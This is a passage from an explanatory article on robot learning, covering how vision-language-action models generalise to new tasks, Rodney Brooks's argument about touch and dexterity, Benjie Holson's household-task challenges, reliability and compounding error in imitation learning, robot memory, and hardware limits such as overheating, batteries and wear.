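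π0.7 does follow unusual instructions better than earlier models. Ai and colleagues told it to put the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin, the opposite of what its training data showed, and it did so far more reliably than π0.5. Overall, they put its success rate at often more than 90% on familiar tasks and 60–80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot.

### Learning from one demonstration

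Some movements are easier to show than to describe, such as pressing two Lego bricks together. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that can learn from a single demonstration. A person does the task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The software places this recording in the model's 30-second memory, followed by the robot's live sensor readings. The model then continues the pattern without any change to its parameters, much as a language model shown one question and its answer will answer the next question in the same style.

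The model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) raised this to 83%. Physical Intelligence's sock-turning robot needed around eight hours of data, although its task was harder.

Generalist AI describes the tasks as simple and the success rates as modest, and it doesn't report how many trials it ran. The robots also did things nobody had shown them. For example, the company fine-tuned the model to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot a dustpan instead. The robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. This suggests flexibility, but the company chose which examples to publish.

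S1, a model from another American startup, Skild AI, succeeded at about 66% of the steps in new tasks. This isn't comparable with GEN-1.5's 59%, which is the share of whole tasks completed, because a robot that fails a third of its steps will rarely finish a task that has several.

### Was the task really new?

All these results depend on the task being absent from the training data, which is surprisingly hard to establish. After a long search for where π0.7 had learned about air fryers, Physical Intelligence's researchers found two of their own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in someone's home, plus some footage in DROID, a public collection of robot data. They said these recordings were quite different from what their robot did, and concluded that π0.7 had combined skills from several sources.

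The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* examined the DROID footage more closely. It shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. With a sweet potato in place of the bottle, those steps make up most of the sweet potato task. Calling the task new therefore somewhat overstates the difference, although π0.7 still had to generalize to a different arm, object and kitchen.

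Such footage is hard to find because people usually search the labels rather than the movements. Someone who opens a drawer and puts a bottle in it may label the recording "put away the bottle", so a search for "air fryer" would miss it. Generalist AI compared its dustpan task with descriptions of 1.9 million scenes and found nothing very similar, but that search could also miss similar movements that were described differently. The model may also have learned about air fryers from pictures and text on the web, which are even harder to trace.

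Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which tasks are new. They argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that whether a task is new makes little practical difference to the user. This is reasonable as long as the robot has learned the pieces it needs. But a company that wants to predict how a robot will do in a million homes needs to know how often a chore will require a piece the robot hasn't learned.

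Researchers retrained π0.7 twice, once without the most varied fifth of its robot data and once without a random fifth. Removing the varied data hurt performance on new short tasks much more, although both versions had the same amount of data left. This is good evidence that variety in the data improves performance on these tasks. A stricter test would be to build a new kind of appliance that opens in an unfamiliar way and see whether a robot could use it from a written description.

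### Language models as planners

The failure with the Finnish flag suggests that VLAs lose some general knowledge, or the ability to act on it, when they learn to control a robot. One remedy would be to have a language model plan the task and coach a VLA through it, as people coached π0.7 through the air fryer. Physical Intelligence similarly hopes that a model like π0.7 could in future think through several ways to do an unfamiliar task, try one, and revise the plan after seeing the result.

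A slow planner doesn't have to slow the robot's movements. π0.7 calculates its next movements in 38 to 127 milliseconds, while the model that generates its pictures takes 1.25 seconds. The two run at the same time, and π0.7 uses the latest picture until a new one is ready.

Better planning would help a robot that can make every movement in a task but can't select the next one, though it wouldn't help a robot that can't carry out a movement such as opening a drawer.

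## Touch and fine handwork

A robot can also fail at a movement because it can't feel what its fingers are doing. Rodney Brooks, the co-founder of Rethink Robotics, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the present generation of humanoids will fail for this reason.

### Brooks's argument

Brooks starts from three big successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He argues that engineers had first put the data into a form worth learning from, although people often credit these successes to programs that learned everything from raw data. Speech software usually cuts sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and measures how strong each band of frequencies is. These methods grew out of telephone engineers' work on how much of a voice they could discard and still have listeners understand the words. Image software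 looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which had already reduced language to symbols.

People have built technology to record and transmit sound, images and text, but nobody has done the same for touch, which Brooks thinks human dexterity depends on. Humanoid companies collect almost no touch data. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts, and Figure, another humanoid maker, planned to train its robots on first-person video of people. Teleoperation adds little because the operator feels hardly any of the forces on the robot. Brooks concludes that these robots won't become dexterous however much video and teleoperation data they get, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years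 away.

He has a commercial interest in this. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why anyone would need those if humanoids are about to take over most jobs.

The first step claims too much. Since 2020, researchers have trained good speech recognizers on raw sound waves, and image networks with much less built-in structure than the ones Brooks describes. These networks generally need more data, so careful preparation seems to reduce that need without being essential. But a program still can't learn from information that the recording leaves out, so the argument depends on how much information about touch a video leaves out.

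### What fingertips tell a person

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, according to work Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo published in 1979. Each fingertip has about 1,000 of them. Brooks describes the four types of receptor and their specialized nerve endings. Merkel cells respond to gentle pressure and help people feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Pacinian corpuscles detect vibrations from farther away, and Ruffini endings detect stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also measure stretch and force.

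Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the next one round. She eventually lights it, but takes about four times as long.

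The demonstration with the matches involved only one person, but Johansson had measured the same effect under controlled conditions. In 1984 he and Göran Westling published experiments in which people used finger and thumb to lift a small object covered in sandpaper, suede or silk. People squeezed the slippery silk harder, but with each surface they used only slightly more force than they needed to stop the object slipping. When it did begin to slip, they tightened their grip within about a tenth of a second. When their fingertips were numbed, they no longer adjusted their grip properly to the surface.

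Practice can make up for some of the loss of touch. In 1971 an illness destroyed Ian Waterman's sense of touch and limb position from the neck down. He taught himself to dress, eat and drive by watching his body. Jonathan Cole's book *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991) describes the constant concentration this took. A robot that learns from hundreds of demonstrations without touch is in a situation more like Waterman's than that of the woman with the matches, who had no time to practise.

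### A key in a lock

Suppose a robot pushing a brass key toward a lock misses the slot by a millimetre and presses the tip against the metal face. (The numbers here are invented but realistic.) A push of 5 newtons is harmless, while 50 newtons might bend the key. Even at 50 newtons the blade shortens by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, so a picture of the key looks the same in both cases.

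The robot now slides the tip of the key sideways to find the slot. If the key is 1.8 millimetres thick and the slot is 2 millimetres wide, they line up over only 0.2 millimetres of travel. At 20 millimetres per second, that takes a hundredth of a second. A force sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second gets ten readings, which show the resistance suddenly dropping. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second will usually miss that moment. The robot would have to slow down to 6 millimetres per second to be sure of one picture, and the gripper would still tend to hide the tip.

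If the key catches on one edge, the lock also pushes it sideways. A sideways push of 2 newtons, 3 centimetres in front of the fingers, twists the key in their grip with a torque of 0.06 newton-metres. The robot can tell which way to move from the direction of the twist.

Slipping is hard to see for a similar reason. When an object starts to slide out of a soft fingertip, the edge of the contact area, where the pressure is lowest, slips first. The middle still holds, so the object as a whole has hardly moved. By the time a camera can detect the movement, the robot has less time to tighten its grip.

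But a camera can measure force indirectly if something soft deforms. Suppose the robot holds the key between rubber pads that give 1 millimetre for every 20 newtons. A push of 5 newtons then shifts the key 0.25 millimetres in the grip, and a push of 50 newtons shifts it 2.5 millimetres. If each pixel in the wrist camera's image covers 0.4 millimetres, the first shift is less than one pixel and the second is about six. The robot can see that it is pushing much too hard, though it couldn't tell 5 newtons from 8.

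### How robots feel

The simplest way to give a robot some sense of touch is to put a force sensor in its wrist. Small strips of metal inside the sensor bend slightly under load, which changes their electrical resistance, and the sensor uses these changes to calculate three forces and three torques. It would detect the key catching on the lock. It can't measure how hard the robot is squeezing an egg, though, because the two fingers push in opposite directions and their forces cancel out before they reach the wrist.

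A robot needs sensors in its fingers to measure how hard it squeezes. A capacitive sensor has two conducting plates with a soft layer between them. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, is inversely proportional to the distance between the plates. Squeezing a 1-millimetre layer to 0.9 millimetres raises the capacitance by 11%. A grid of these sensors gives a map of pressure. A magnetic sensor measures how a magnet moves inside a rubber skin, so it can also detect sideways pulling.

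GelSight, a touch sensor from MIT, has a camera inside the robot's finger. The camera faces the back of a clear, soft pad with a reflective coating, while coloured lights shine on the pad from different sides. When an object dents the pad, the colours at each point show which way the surface slopes, and software adds up the slopes to get the shape of the dent. Dots on the pad show how far the surface is stretching sideways. If the dots near the edge of the contact area start to move differently from those in the middle, the object is beginning to slip. The sensor's output is an image, so researchers can process it with the same kinds of network they use for vision.

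Vibration is useful too. In *Vision-only manipulation is hitting a wall*, a post on the blog of Robotiq, which sells grippers, Duchaine (2026) recalls laboratory results from about 2016 in which vibration data detected slipping with 92% accuracy and predicted failed grasps with 83% accuracy. Those figures don't measure how much the sensor helps a robot finish a job.

Engineers can record touch, but only crudely and without a common format, so a recording from one kind of sensor is of limited use to a robot with another. Brooks himself describes one promising way to collect touch data, from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove-like device with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the person feels the forces on the robot hand's joints.

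### Why hands are fragile and expensive

Most robots still use grippers with two fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of them. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and durable enough for industrial work.

The difficulty is partly leverage. If a fingertip 8 centimetres from the knuckle pushes with 20 newtons, the knuckle must supply 1.6 newton-metres of torque. A cable pulling on a pulley of 1 centimetre radius then carries 160 newtons, eight times the force at the fingertip. Motors strong enough for this are hard to fit into a hand, so designers often put them in the forearm and run cables to the fingers. The cables stretch and wear, and a hand may need dozens of them. The fingers also hit things first when the robot makes a mistake, and touch sensors have to sit on the outside,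 where they take the most damage.

Benjie Holson, the roboticist who set the household tasks, worked in 2008 on a robot hand with 22 separate movements. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) he recalls that it was "crazy hard" to control and that keeping the cables at the right tension was just as bad. The robot's other hand was a big two-fingered gripper, which he ended up using for most remotely controlled tasks.

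Robot hands are getting cheaper. The parts for the LEAP Hand, a design that Kenneth Shaw and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published in 2023, cost about $2,000, an eighth of the price of a common research hand. But it has no touch sensors as standard, and Holson told Scientific American that touch technology is still far worse than cameras, and more expensive and delicate.

### Holson's first list

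Holson's 15 tasks were almost a direct test of Brooks's argument. The two worked together at Robust.AI at the time, and Brooks cited the list as a sample of what people can do and robots can't. Holson thought current methods had four weaknesses: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of separate fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. Robots can fold towels despite these weaknesses, so he looked for tasks that would require overcoming them. He allowed a robot up to ten times as long as he had taken himself.

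He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. By January 2026, robots had done 12 of the 15.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
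| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet hands | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

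Some accounts credit Physical Intelligence with 10 tasks and others with 11, depending on whether they count peeling an orange. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company says it didn't count this as a success because its robot used a metal tool, which broke the rules. The task with the key was also borderline, because Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, but the robot picked its key up from a table. In his January 2026 follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson accepted the result but left open a harder version in which the robot uses only one hand.

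The robots did all this with pincers and cameras, without force sensors. Holson wrote that he had expected peanut butter and window cleaning to need force feedback, and keys and socks to need hands with many fingers, in a passage reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. He told Scientific American that a camera close to the fingers shows how rubber, bread and knife deform, so the robot can judge forces from the images, as in the example of the key.

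Touch could raise the 52% average success rate considerably, but that rate doesn't show that the robots failed for lack of touch. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most tasks and made no special effort to raise reliability. On average the robots got 72% of the way through a task. An ordinary vision-language model that the company fine-tuned without robot pretraining got 9% of the way and never finished, so the pretraining clearly mattered a great deal. Two of the failures came from the shape of the gripper, which was too wide for a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

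A Chinese company may since have solved orange peeling. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a robot from Star Motion Era peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's robot took 2 minutes 46 seconds with a tool. The report gives no success rate, so the result could come from a single lucky attempt.

The time limit helped the robots by allowing them to work at a tenth of human speed. At that pace, a robot has ten times as many chances to detect from its camera images that something is going wrong.

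### Holson's second list

Holson's January 2026 list was harder. Its 15 tasks include hammering a nail, separating an egg with its own shell, opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and sorting a hand of poker cards. As of early September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them, and nobody seems to have claimed one since. Robots had trouble hammering nails at the humanoid games in Beijing in August, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026).

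Eight months without a success, after robots completed most of the first list in three months, is weaker support for Brooks than it looks, because many of the new tasks are hard for reasons other than touch. Putting on a duvet cover takes reach and strength, and took Holson himself more than four minutes. Catching an egg takes speed. An egg that arrives at 3 metres per second and stops within 5 centimetres takes about a thirtieth of a second to stop. That is too quick even for human reflexes, so people start moving the hand back before the egg lands. The paperback and the granola bar are better tests of touch, since the robot has to separate one page from the next or pinch thin plastic without a clear view of either.

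### The same robot with and without touch

The most direct way to test how much touch matters is to train the same policy with and without force readings. Liang and colleagues did this with their refrigerator robot and found that torque readings hardly mattered for fetching a can but were essential for flipping a box against a wall. The robot has to keep pressing the box against the wall with the right force to turn it, and a rigid box looks much the same whether the robot is pressing hard or barely touching it.

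*ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference over a wider range of tasks. Adding force readings to a version of π0 raised its average success rate by about 23 percentage points on tasks such as inserting a plug. The researchers also added a new part to the network to combine force with vision, so the force readings may not account for the whole improvement.

Neither robot had anything like human skin. The results suggest that a few force readings can be enough for tasks that depend on steady pressure but are nearly useless for other tasks.

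Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan uses touch to put items into crowded fabric compartments, where it can't add one without pushing others aside. It pushes them with a flat blade, while force sensors detect contact and measure how hard it is pushing. Small conveyor belts in its gripper then slide the new item in. To take items out again, Vulcan uses a camera and a suction cup. When Amazon presented the robot in May 2025, it said that Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses and would call a person for the rest. By then, the system had put away more than 500,000 items. Vulcan shows that a robot can put touch to commercial use without a humanlike hand, although these figures don't come from a controlled comparison.

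### Which steps hold up

Brooks's best-supported claim is that people need touch for fast, reliable handwork. Johansson's experiments show this directly, and the box-flipping result shows that a robot can also have trouble without touch.

The case for applying this human evidence to robots has weakened. Brooks wrote that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" to infer how to be dexterous. Within three months, robots without force sensors were using keys and spreading peanut butter. He could fairly answer that a robot that takes several times as long as a person and fails half the time isn't dexterous by human standards. But the woman with numbed fingertips was also slow and clumsy, and she still lit the match. Lack of touch seems to make many tasks slower and less reliable, but only some of them impossible.

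His description of the industry is also going out of date. Figure, one of the two companies he singled out for relying on video, presented a new system, Helix 02, in January 2026. According to Robots and Startups, it did a four-minute task with 61 separate actions, and the company credited its dexterity to touch sensors and cameras in the palms. If other companies follow, Brooks could be right that humanoids need touch but wrong about how long they will take to become useful.

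## Rare failures, long tasks and hardware that wears out

A robot can have good hands and a good policy and still fail too often to be worth buying. In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. That is excellent for a learned policy in a factory, but a factory manager might still not want a robot that fails 4% of the time.

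Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into trays in the order the line needed them, at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Its arms and hands were controlled by Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job.

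The 96% is hard to interpret. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how long the task lasted, how many trials were run or how fast the line moved. The report describes the robot as working autonomously but gives no figure for how often someone had to free a stuck bracket or restart the machine. The 96% could also refer to either single brackets or whole trays. One failure in 25 attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99.9% for the robot's true success rate, while 20 failures in 500 would give about 94% to 97.5%.

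The model's laboratory results are easier to interpret. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives success rates for some of them.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
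| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are among the largest gains, since the typical improvement was between 30% and 100% of the earlier rate. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that robot learning has stalled. But on most of these tasks, robots went from being unable to succeed to being fairly likely to, and a factory needs a robot that is nearly certain to succeed.

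### What the last few percent are worth

A hypothetical robot that picks one part a minute makes 480 picks in an eight-hour shift. With a 96% success rate, it fails about 19 times a shift, or once every 25 minutes. To fail only once a shift, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% (1 − 1/480). That increase of 3.8 percentage points means eliminating about 18 of every 19 failures.

The time lost to a failure depends on what happens next. If the robot drops a bracket back into the bin and picks it up again, it loses a few seconds. A wrong bracket in a tray could hold up the line, and a bracket jammed under the gripper stops the robot until someone walks over. If each failure took a person two minutes, the robot with a 96% success rate would use up 38 minutes of that person's shift.

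High reliability also takes a long time to prove. A manufacturer that wants to show with 95% confidence that its robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time needs about 3,000 picks in a row without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), by the calculation RAND used for cars. That takes just over six shifts. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4,740 picks. A robot that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 picks without a failure, so the manufacturer needs one that is much better. Even a robot that succeeds 99.99% of the time has only a 74% chance.

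### How small errors compound

A tray that needs ten brackets is a task with ten steps. If each step succeeds 96% of the time and the steps are independent, the robot fills the tray correctly

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%

of the time. With fifty steps the figure is 13%.

The steps are often not independent, though. A robot that grips a shirt two centimetres too far to the left makes a crooked first fold, so the second fold starts from a shirt unlike any in its demonstrations. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake that takes it even further from the demonstrations, which is compounding error in the stricter sense.

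Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon worked out in 2010 how bad it can get in imitation learning. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at any one step, measured in the situations an expert would have reached. If each wrong step costs at most 1, the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T² × ε

The robot has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε. After that mistake, it may be in a situation the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, up to T steps in all.

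In a hypothetical example, a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake every later step is also wrong. It averages 0.5 wrong steps on a 100-step task and 48 on a 1,000-step task, so a task ten times as long produces almost a hundred times as many wrong steps. If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

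Real robots rarely do as badly as the bound allows, because many situations leave room for error. Engineers can also reduce the number of decisions by having a policy output movements in chunks, so that 50 movements take one decision instead of 50. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses chunks for some of its tasks, partly to limit compounding errors.

#### Training on the robot's own mistakes

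Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a better remedy in 2011, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The team first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations, then lets the robot run it and get into situations caused by its own mistakes. An expert labels each of those situations with the correct action. The team then retrains the policy on the old and new examples together, and repeats the process for many rounds. Pomerleau had done something similar for ALVINN by shifting its road images sideways, but he had to guess which mistakes the network would make.

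With DAgger, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Roughly, it is at most

u × T × ε

where ε is now the error in situations the robot actually gets into, and u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The guarantee requires enough rounds of training, an expert who can supply the right action everywhere, and a policy able to learn those actions.

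DAgger also requires u to stay small. A driver who drifts toward the edge of a lane can steer back in a second or two, so u is small however long the journey is. But a robot that breaks an egg by mistake can't repair it. If one slip ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger therefore helps most when mistakes can be reversed.

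Even an expert can't look at a picture of a two-armed robot and write down the right angle for every joint, so researchers usually have a person take over by remote control when the robot gets into trouble, then train the robot on the correction. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *π*0.6*, but warned that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that even experts do it inconsistently. They found corrections useful for removing large mistakes, but less useful for subtler matters such as speed.

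### Why recovery changes the arithmetic

The 66% for ten steps assumes that a failed step ends the task. Suppose instead that the robot notices half of its failures and tries each of those steps once more, again with a 96% chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.96 ≈ 97.9%

and the whole task succeeds 81% of the time. If the robot notices nine failures in ten, the task succeeds 95% of the time. The robot is no better at gripping than before, and the whole gain comes from noticing mistakes and having a second chance.

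Detecting failure deserves about as much attention as avoiding it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that checks for success or failure in raw video instead of still images, so that it can catch problems mid-step. 智东西 reports that Google DeepMind has also used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to work out from videos why a robot failed, then to test fixes in simulation and on real robots. That could save engineers a lot of time, but it happens during development and doesn't help a robot that has just dropped something.

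A robot also needs to know what to do after a failure, but most demonstrations contain only successes. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) let a VLA attempt tasks on its own and trained a second action generator on its failures. When the robot is working, the software steers its movements away from what the second generator would do. This raised success rates on short and long tasks, and nobody had to list the possible failures beforehand. The robot also has to repair the mistakes it doesn't avoid, so they used a motion planner to turn some of the failures into examples of recovery.

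### What has made robots more reliable

Practice on the real task has produced some of the best results. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence developed RECAP, a method for improving a VLA through reinforcement learning, and used it to train π*0.6.

People first label each attempt as a success or a failure. From these labels a separate network learns to estimate V, which is minus the number of steps the robot still needs to finish, with a large penalty if it is heading for failure. The software then rates each stretch of movement by its advantage:

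A = V(after) − V(before) − N

where N is the number of steps the stretch took. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot needs 100 more steps, so V is −100. If it needs only 80 more after ten steps, A is −80 + 100 − 10 = 10, and the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule. If it fumbles and now needs 130, A is −40.

Movements with an advantage above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative", except that human corrections always count as positive. The policy trains on all the movements and their labels. When the robot is working, the software requests positive movements. The policy can therefore learn from its failures without copying them, much as π0.7 later did with its quality scores.

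On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues measured on button-up shirts. In a separate test, they used RECAP to correct one fault, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

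The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. Such runs are good evidence that the system doesn't break down, but they can still include many failures. A robot that took the full 200 seconds allowed per coffee would attempt 234 coffees in 13 hours, and at a 90% success rate, about 23 would fail. Training still depended on people to judge the attempts, correct the robot and reset the scene.

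Dyna Robotics, an American startup, reported a higher success rate on a simpler job. In April 2025 it said that its DYNA-1 model had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. That is about five badly folded napkins, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.6% to 99.8%. The result is strong evidence that a learned policy can keep working for 24 hours. But a badly folded napkin does no harm and doesn't prevent the robot from folding the next one, so errors had little chance to compound.

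Lei and colleagues went further, succeeding in all 1,000 trials. They trained policies for eight tasks, including folding boxes, pouring and putting oranges into a juicer. Imitation alone, with the better of two methods, succeeded 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning on recorded attempts raised this to 92%, and a final stage of live practice raised it to 100%. Their juicing robot then served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

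The thousand trials cover eight tasks and two versions of the policy, so most individual results rest on 50 trials. Fifty successes out of 50 support a true success rate of at least 94%, with 95% confidence. The longest test, 250 folded towels, supports a rate of at least 98.8%. When Lei and colleagues changed the conditions, such as by using differently shaped towels or water instead of nuts, average success fell to 90%. Pouring into a new container succeeded 60% of the time even after extra training. A robot can thus be almost perfect at a task and still be unreliable at a slightly different one, the same weakness that robots show with unfamiliar tasks.

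A robot can practise one job in a manageable amount of time. For each task, Lei and colleagues' method took about 115 demonstrations and 1,000 attempts, or 14 hours in all. At that rate, one robot could practise 300 household chores in about six months of continuous work. But a person has to be there to reset the scene, and the robot might have to repeat some of the practice in a different kitchen.

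Reliability has also risen between generations of general models. A company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models reported higher success rates and shorter cycle times with π0.6 than with π0.5. It also reported "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", though it still needed that team.

### Remembering what has been done

Some long tasks also fail because the robot's policy uses only the current camera images, which may not show what the robot has already done. Salted soup looks like unsalted soup, so the images don't show whether the robot has already added salt. The robot may open the same empty cupboard repeatedly, because the closed door looks the same before and after the robot has checked inside.

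There are too many past images to feed them all to the policy, which would be the obvious fix. In an invented but realistic example, three cameras each take ten pictures a second, and each picture becomes 256 tokens. That makes 7,680 tokens a second, or almost seven million in fifteen minutes of work. Understanding AI puts the output of a robot's sensors at up to a terabyte a day.

Giving a policy more history can also make it worse. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a driving policy whose view included the brake light on the car's dashboard. In the demonstrations the light was on whenever the driver braked, so the policy learned to brake when the light was on instead of when a pedestrian was ahead. A record of past movements is just as misleading. A robot in a demonstration mostly continues what it was doing a moment earlier, so the policy can score well in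 training by repeating the previous movement.

In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM), which stores recent and older events differently. The model keeps compressed video of the recent past, which helps when an arm blocks the camera or a grasp has just failed. For older events it keeps a running text summary, noting for example that the plates are in the cupboard and the pan still needs washing. Thirty notes of 20 tokens each take up 600 tokens, while video could take up millions. With MEM, the company's robots could do tasks lasting more than ten minutes, and Understanding AI puts the limit at about 15.

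A summary is only useful if it contains what the robot will later need. Unless the model was trained to record such things, its note that the pan is back on the stove will leave out that the pan is hot. Fifteen minutes is also short compared with the hours it takes to paint a room or assemble kitchen cabinets.

Theophile Gervet, the president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI he wasn't worried about this. He thinks robotics companies should build skills that last five to ten minutes and leave long-term planning to companies that make general-purpose AI. Understanding AI objected that people often change their plans because of something they learn while working. A person who finds that a cabinet wall is crumbling will switch to different screws for all the shelves. If the drilling model doesn't pass that information to the planning model, the robot will keep using the wrong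 screws.

### Heat, batteries and loose cables

Long tasks also require hardware that can keep running. Researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that lets a person control a humanoid robot's whole body by moving their own. They reported in 2025 that the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched.

Crouching is hard on a robot's electric motors because they have to produce torque even when the robot is still. Torque is roughly proportional to the current, while the heat in the windings is proportional to the square of the current. Holding twice the load therefore produces four times the heat, which doesn't escape easily from a motor packed inside a slim leg.

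Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Understanding AI, says the G1, a common and fairly cheap humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, used to carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to rest for 30 to 60. He said in July 2026 that operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. That raises the share of time the robot can work from about 8–14% to 33–60%, but still leaves it idle for much of the day. Better components might solve the problem, since Unitree keeps its prices low and other makers' robots may run cooler.

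Batteries also limit how long a robot can work. Unitree rates the G1 at about two hours per charge, Apptronik rated its first Apollo at four hours per battery pack, and Figure rates its Figure 03 at five. None of these would last a ten-hour shift. A bigger battery adds weight that the legs have to carry, so it also increases power use and heat. Swapping batteries works better, and the Chinese company UBTech has shown a humanoid, Walker S2, that changes its own in about three minutes. In a factory, swapping makes battery life mainly a matter of cost, though a legged robot can still fall if its battery dies unexpectedly.

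Wear is harder to plan for because it appears only after long use. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's humanoids loaded sheet metal for more than 1,250 hours at a plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The forearm, where motors, electronics and moving cables share a small, hot space, failed most often. Figure removed one circuit board and the moving cables from the next model's wrist. The company calls the failures minimal but gives no count. The test was also short for factory equipment, since buyers expect an ordinary robot arm to run for tens of thousands of hours.

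A few of Agility Robotics' humanoids developed a fault that no short test would have found. After working for some time, they began to fall over when they crouched, but worked perfectly once they stood up again. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in, so an engineer who examined a standing robot would have found nothing wrong.

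Better AI would not have prevented that fault. Software can detect a hot motor or a weakening joint and change how the robot moves, but it can't make a cable last longer.

### Falling, and the missing safety standard

When something goes wrong with an ordinary factory robot, the safest response is usually to cut the power. Brakes then lock the arm in place. A robot on a wide wheeled base also stays upright without power. But most legged humanoids have to balance actively, so cutting the power makes them fall.

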